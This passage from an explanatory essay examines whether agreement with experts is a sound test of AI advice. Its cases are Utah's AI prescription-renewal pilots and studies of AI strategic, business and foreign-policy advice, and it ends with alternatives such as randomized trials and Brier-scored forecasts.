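Agreement can also hide problems with the list of drugs. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, one of the two drugs that more than doubled the death rate among heart attack patients in the CAST trial. Some patients who haven't had a heart attack have good reasons to take it, but a heart attack since the last prescription could make a renewal dangerous. If the AI and the physician both missed the heart attack, the renewal would count as a success.

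Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about the drugs on the list, including those for irregular heartbeats. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, and the state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats. The memorandum also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the patient to a physician.

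### The state's defense

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior drugs for months or years. The second point also casts doubt on step 3, that the experts' choices lead to good outcomes, because physicians may renew outdated drugs too.

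The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates with them. Full review is a good reason to think Phase 1 is reasonably safe, but it doesn't show that the AI will be safe once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance.

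The state also has some evidence for step 4, that the disagreements do little harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale. The grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This evidence is more useful than a count of disagreements alone.

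Officials also argue in the memorandum that ordinary renewals are often not very careful. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. They argue that a slightly imperfect renewal service could be a big improvement for someone who would otherwise go without the drug.

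This is a strong argument for running the pilot, but it makes agreement with physicians less reassuring. If physicians often renew prescriptions without much thought, an AI can match their decisions without being careful either. The memorandum also concedes that the comparison with emergency and pharmacy refills has limits. A patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, and neither a single check of pharmacy records nor a single chat with an AI reliably captures it.

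The state would have to compare patients' outcomes to find out whether the service is better than ordinary renewals. It could randomly choose some eligible patients to be offered the service first, then check over the following months whether they missed fewer doses or went to the hospital less often than the others. The state says it is tracking adherence, safety and cost, but its status page put most outcome measures in later phases, once safety was better established. Looking for obvious dangers first is sensible, but the state might relax physician review before it has any outcomes to compare.

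The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, objected to such a move in June. It told the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly approves and denies refills. It also warned of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If Doctronic's reviewers have this bias, they will agree with the AI more often than they would if they decided before seeing its recommendation.

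The college also cited the renewals that physicians had questioned as a reason to keep physicians involved. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a second physician usually disagreed with the first. But the college's main point about agreement rates doesn't depend on that evidence.

Since the dispute, the state has set up a working group with the board. New proposals now go to that group and to outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

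### Acne prescriptions, and where the pilots stand

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the conditions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

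Nolla's AI has a harder task in one respect, because no clinician has already chosen a drug for the patient. But it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner. Because acne is visible, Nolla could also ask patients for photographs a few months later and have dermatologists judge whether their skin had improved. This would test whether the treatment worked instead of whether clinicians agreed with it.

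*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion, August AI and Nolla, whose pilot had started four days earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that Doctronic's executives had expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but the company was still in Phase 1 in August. The original 12-month term of Doctronic's agreement ran until late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

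## Rating AI strategic advice by agreement with experts

Doctors renew the same prescriptions thousands of times, so Utah could eventually count how patients fared. Strategic advice is about one-off decisions, such as whether a firm should buy a rival, a ministry should impose sanctions or an army should defend an island. There is rarely a second case to compare with the first, so researchers usually rate AI strategic advice by expert opinion.

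### The four steps in a foreign ministry

Suppose a neighboring state closes a strait to a country's cargo ships. The country's foreign ministry asks an AI model what to do, and the model recommends naval escorts. The developer has shown that the model made the same choice as a panel of retired diplomats in 90 of 100 written crisis scenarios. The ministry wants to infer that escorts will probably work.

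Step 1, agreement in nearly all cases, depends heavily on how the developer recorded the choices. Two plans may both be recorded as "sanctions" but differ in which goods they cover, which allies join and what would end them. Counting them as a match would hide those differences, as coarse treatment records do in cancer studies.

Step 2 requires the 100 written crises to resemble the real one. The diplomats and the model read the same short description of each, but in a real crisis, important facts are secret and the other side may be lying about its aims. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that this makes decisions hard both to make and to judge.

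Step 3 requires evidence that the diplomats' choices lead to good outcomes, and nobody has run a trial of escorts against sanctions.

Step 4, that the remaining disagreements do little harm, is the riskiest. The bound of (1 − c) × D still holds if all 90 matches are strict, but D can be far larger than in medicine. D is at most the remaining years of life for Anna Berg, but for the ministry it could be the difference between a settlement and a war, so even 10% disagreement could lead to a disaster.

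### How strategy differs from cancer care

| | Cancer care | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind experts' choices | Randomized trials for many decisions | Mostly history, theory and experience |
| Experts' accuracy | Trials and survival records allow some checks | Usually unknown, and often poor where researchers have measured it |
| Options | Named drugs, doses and operations | Open-ended plans that combine many measures |
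| Similar cases | Often thousands of patients | Few or none |
| Delay before results | Weeks to ten years or more | Weeks to decades, with many other causes at work |

Strategic decisions don't always take longer to show results. A sales campaign can fail within a month, whereas a study of ten-year cancer survival takes ten years. But in strategy it is usually harder to work out what caused the result. Pozniak and Sania note that the consequences of a diplomatic decision can unfold over months or years, involve other actors and be hard to attribute to any single choice. Cancer researchers account for other causes by comparing large groups of patients, but the ministry has only one strait and can't make that kind of comparison.

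People may also disagree about whether the result was good. A government may want security, trade, legitimacy and re-election at once, and Pozniak and Sania argue that this makes defining success partly a political act. A rival can also prepare for the move that most experts would recommend, a problem doctors don't face when they choose the standard drug for a tumor.

The best-known evidence on experts' accuracy comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and compared them with what happened. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites Tetlock's 2005 book for the finding that even seasoned experts often do no better than chance. A model that always agreed with such experts would also do no better than chance.

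Forecasting is only part of giving advice, though. A diplomat who can't predict whether a government will survive the year may still know that an ally will refuse to join sanctions. Experts also differ in how accurately they forecast, and Csaszar and colleagues cite later research in which teamwork and structured updating of beliefs showed promise for improving forecasts. An evaluator who wants to judge advice by its agreement with experts should therefore first find out how accurate those particular experts have been.

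### Studies that compare models with experts' choices

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used expert choices as the standard for judging language models. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Language models then simulated teams playing the same game. Over two moves, a team could take up to 21 actions, such as holding fire, firing at Chinese vessels or calling up reservists.

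The researchers compared how often the experts and the models took each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, did best by this measure, with no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

That doesn't mean it was the best strategist. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to imitate human teams, not to give good advice, and designed the game to have no best action. Matching frequencies is also easier than matching choices, because a model could fire as often as the experts did but in different situations. The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let an AI weapon operate fully automatically. Those differences matter more than whether it increased defense production as often as the experts did.

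In business, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared language models' rankings with those of human experts. Each of their two studies used 60 business models, which were generated by AI in the first study and taken from a competition in the second. A language model's single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations removes much of the random variation, so this suggests that the language models and the experts use similar criteria for a good business, but it doesn't show that those criteria are right.

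*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a model's evaluations of business plans and those of experienced investors. Investors were also at least as interested in plans written by GPT-3.5 as in those of entrepreneurs admitted to a leading startup program. Csaszar and colleagues warn that, without data on outcomes, high agreement could reflect biases that investors and models share.

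Other researchers avoid the problem by not scoring answers as right or wrong. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers state that the test has no ground truth and measures only the models' preferences. For instance, the models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. The 2026 version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, covers eight models. A ministry could use such results to anticipate a model's leanings, but would still have to decide whether they are wise.

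One practical problem with agreement rates is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times each. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. All five answers were the same for only 43% of these prompts, so an expert's fixed choice could match all five on at most 43%.

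### Studies in which experts grade the advice

Two studies from August 2026 asked experts to rate the models' answers. They reached very different verdicts.

In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four models the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. Eight faculty members asked about topics such as deterrence and US strategy in the Western Hemisphere, followed up with impromptu questions and graded the answers. All four passed, with Anthropic's Claude averaging an A and the other three a B+.

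The examiners knew they were grading AI. Before the exam, they had predicted grades between B+ and A−, close to those they gave, so their expectations may have influenced the results. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts. The examiners also valued different things. One gave Claude an A+ in every category for being comprehensive and organized, while another preferred candidates to state an opinion and defend it.

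Even with blinding, the exam would show only that a model can discuss strategy as well as officers who pass. Linking exam grades to outcomes would require evidence that officers with better grades go on to choose better strategies.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, were much less impressed with the models. They had 47 experts write 413 business tasks based on cases from their careers, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Experts graded the answers of six models without knowing which model wrote each one. An answer counted as solving a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

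| | Tasks solved | Checklist met | General quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 tasks) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5, the best model (413 tasks) | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |

The design favored the humans in two ways. Authors had to rewrite each task until a smaller model failed to meet more than 60% of its checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. An evaluator who kept only the cases Watson got wrong would also have found a large gap. The people who wrote the checklists also wrote the human answers, which may explain why the humans led by 33 percentage points on the checklist but by only 0.19 points on general quality.

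The graders still ranked the human answer first in 74% of the 33 tasks, and they had not written those answers themselves, so the humans' lead is probably real. Its size is hard to say because the graders often disagreed, and the correlation between two graders' quality scores for the same answer was only 0.29. Averages over hundreds of tasks can still rank the models fairly reliably.

Each task came from a case that its author had worked on, so many authors presumably know what their company did and how it turned out. Arnal and colleagues could have asked them, which would have given at least some evidence on whether the checklist items had helped.

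### Profits in Kenya

In a randomized trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used business results to evaluate AI advice. Their working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describes two groups totaling 640 small business owners. One group could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions on WhatsApp. The other received a business training guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing later changes. Owners in both groups reported their revenue and profit in surveys over the next two months.

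The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But the AI adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most, and may have raised it by more than 15% for the stronger half.

The loss is better established than the gain. In the working paper, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger businesses' gain ran from −0.02 to 0.38 standard deviations, which just includes zero. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* states the 15% gain without mentioning this uncertainty. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the advice very probably affected them differently.

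A panel of business experts could hardly have predicted this difference from the advice. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, each with about two dozen suggestions, so the panel would have rated both sets of advice about the same. Otis and colleagues think the difference came from which suggestions the owners followed. Among the weaker owners, 39% of those without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and access to the AI raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their particular business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber cafe.

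Otis and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. If it is right, the argument from agreement also requires that the people taking the advice can tell when to follow it. An expert might reasonably approve a list of suggestions that includes discounts, because an expert would know when not to use them, but the people who most need advice may be the least able to judge this.

### An adviser better than its judges

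When an aid is better than the experts, its best advice lowers its agreement rate. Csaszar and colleagues compared both models and people with actual results, so their study can be used to estimate how much an agreement rate would miss.

The researchers took 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. For each pair of projects, about 20 language models predicted which one would raise more. A group of 346 managers did the same for a few pairs each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects. The models and people all used the same anonymous summaries, and the researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising ended.

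| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs ordered correctly | Share of top-five funds captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's five favorites with the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers did well on this measure even though they ranked the projects poorly overall, because many of their mistakes were about mediocre projects. The best investor ranked the projects more accurately overall but missed some of the biggest successes. So even when the results are known, which forecaster is best depends partly on which errors the evaluator cares about.

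The comparison somewhat favors the models, since the best of 20 will usually look better than the best of three. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor in the first column could also be due to chance (p = 0.063). But several models had correlations above 0.60, and Gemini and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest on a second set of 26 projects.

Suppose an evaluator didn't know the projects' results and scored Gemini by how often it picked the same project as the best investor. If Gemini's errors were independent of the investor's, the two would agree on about 60% of pairs (0.79 × 0.67 + 0.21 × 0.33). Software that copied the investor would agree on 100% of pairs, but it would be right on only 67% of them, compared with 79% for Gemini.

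Gemini and the investor would differ on the other 40% of pairs, made up of 26% where Gemini would be right and 14% where the investor would be. An agreement rate counts all 40% against Gemini. However the errors are distributed, an aid that is right 12 percentage points more often than an expert must disagree with that expert in at least 12% of cases. Equivalently, the aid's gain over the expert can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. This is also why AlphaGo Zero could match professionals' moves less often than a weaker network did.

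Adding expert judgment to a better forecaster's can make the forecast less accurate. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation with the actual ranking fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

Crowdfunding is an unusually easy setting for such a test because the results arrive within weeks and no rival is trying to defeat the forecast. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the models might do worse where the future looks less like the past or where competitors react. We can't tell from this study whether a model would also give a ministry better advice than its diplomats.

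### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

The same problem can arise in training if developers use expert ratings to teach a model what good advice is. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a version of this problem by training a strong language model on the answers of a weaker one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising software more capable than themselves. The strong model usually became more accurate than the weaker one because it already had much of the ability the tasks required, but it also learned to copy some of the weaker model's errors. The researchers could tell the two effects apart because they knew the correct answers.

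Later theoretical work fits these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the quality of the weak model is one of the main limits on the strong one, and that developers should not train the strong model for too long on the weak model's answers. It also proves that for some tasks, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree, so more disagreement would be a good sign in those cases.

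The assumptions can't hold for every model, since a model that answered at random would also often disagree with its teacher. To check whether they hold, developers would need correct answers, which they rarely have for strategic advice. If they trained a model on the ratings of executives or generals, its agreement rate could therefore rise while its advice got worse, and they couldn't tell from the ratings.

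### What experts can still catch

Defenders of expert review can reply that experts don't need to know the best plan to recognize a terrible one, and this is largely right. The doctors who objected to bevacizumab for a bleeding patient did not have to know which other drug would work best.

Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) tested six models on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution. Two five-person teams of the institute's researchers rated the advice. *AI on the Frontline* reports that the models gave dangerous advice without making basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. Experienced mediators can probably spot this, even if they can't predict which peace plan will succeed.

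IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. ChatGPT scored highest, at 47, which was still below the passing grade of 50. The scores depend partly on the prompts, since IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that simple changes to them reduced the main problems. These ratings measure process, so they can identify careless advice, but two careful plans may still lead to very different results.

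The War College examiners also caught factual errors. ChatGPT described an outdated procedure for acquiring weapons as the current one, and Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the one for all the armed services. Finding such errors is useful whether or not the examiners are good strategists.

Experts can also reject plans that are impossible to carry out. In a US Air Force experiment, AI tools produced ten plans for attacking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. These were tactical plans, which are easier to check than strategy because fuel and range limit what aircraft can do.

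In a later experiment, 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. If about half of the human plans were not viable, matching one of them would have been a poor test of whether an AI plan was viable, so someone had to check each plan against the facts.

Expert review is therefore more useful when reviewers give reasons that others can check. For example, others can check the objection "The tankers can't reach that area", which can rule out a plan regardless of who wrote it. A reviewer who says only "I wouldn't do it that way" may be reacting to a blunder or to an idea better than their own.

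### Tests that add information

An aid could state forecasts along with its advice. In the strait example, the model might put the chance that the strait reopens within six months at 60% with escorts and 20% with sanctions. The diplomats, who prefer sanctions, might say 30% with escorts and 70% with sanctions. Suppose the ministry imposes sanctions and the strait stays closed. A common way to score the forecasts is the Brier score:

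(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The model scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the diplomats 0.7² = 0.49.

The model can earn this score even though the ministry rejected its advice, which an agreement study would have recorded only as a disagreement. The result doesn't show that escorts would have worked, because nobody can score a forecast about an option the ministry didn't take. But if an aid repeatedly predicts the results of people's choices better than they do, it deserves more attention when it recommends a different choice.

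A single forecast is very weak evidence of skill. Someone who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Showing that difference reliably would take well over 100 such forecasts. One piece of advice can include several forecasts, perhaps about how insurers, allies and the neighbor's government will react, although their results may be related. The aid and the experts should answer the same questions, chosen in advance by someone else, so that neither can pick easy ones.

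Pozniak and Sania doubt that evaluators can verify the outcomes of foreign policy decisions, and recommend dividing the work into smaller tasks that evaluators can check. Forecasts of near-term events fit this approach fairly well and can be quick to collect. Csaszar and colleagues collected all of theirs within 72 hours.

If many organizations face broadly similar decisions, researchers can test the advice in a randomized trial. The Kenyan trial randomized owners' access to the adviser and compared average profits, so it could measure the effect of the advice even though the owners faced different problems. One was thinking of changing a restaurant menu, and another wanted to sell more than milk. Banks and business training programs could run similar trials with their own clients, and should report results separately for weaker and stronger firms. However, two months of profits from small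 businesses provide little evidence about the quality of advice on a merger, and a navy cannot run such a trial with real wars.

Simulations can produce results faster. Csaszar and colleagues cite research in which language models outperformed people in a business simulation. But a simulation's designers decide which strategies succeed, so a good score shows that the model does well under their rules.

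For decisions that trials cannot cover, evaluators could have a blinded panel review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, with all plans rewritten in the same short format. Reviewers would first list any factual errors or practical obstacles, such as too few ships for the escorts, and then say which plan they prefer. Evaluators could act on the obstacles immediately and compare the preferences with what happens later.

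Using old crises would give the evaluators results to compare with straight away. But the model may have learned how those crises ended from its training data. Csaszar and colleagues chose projects that were still raising money to avoid this problem.
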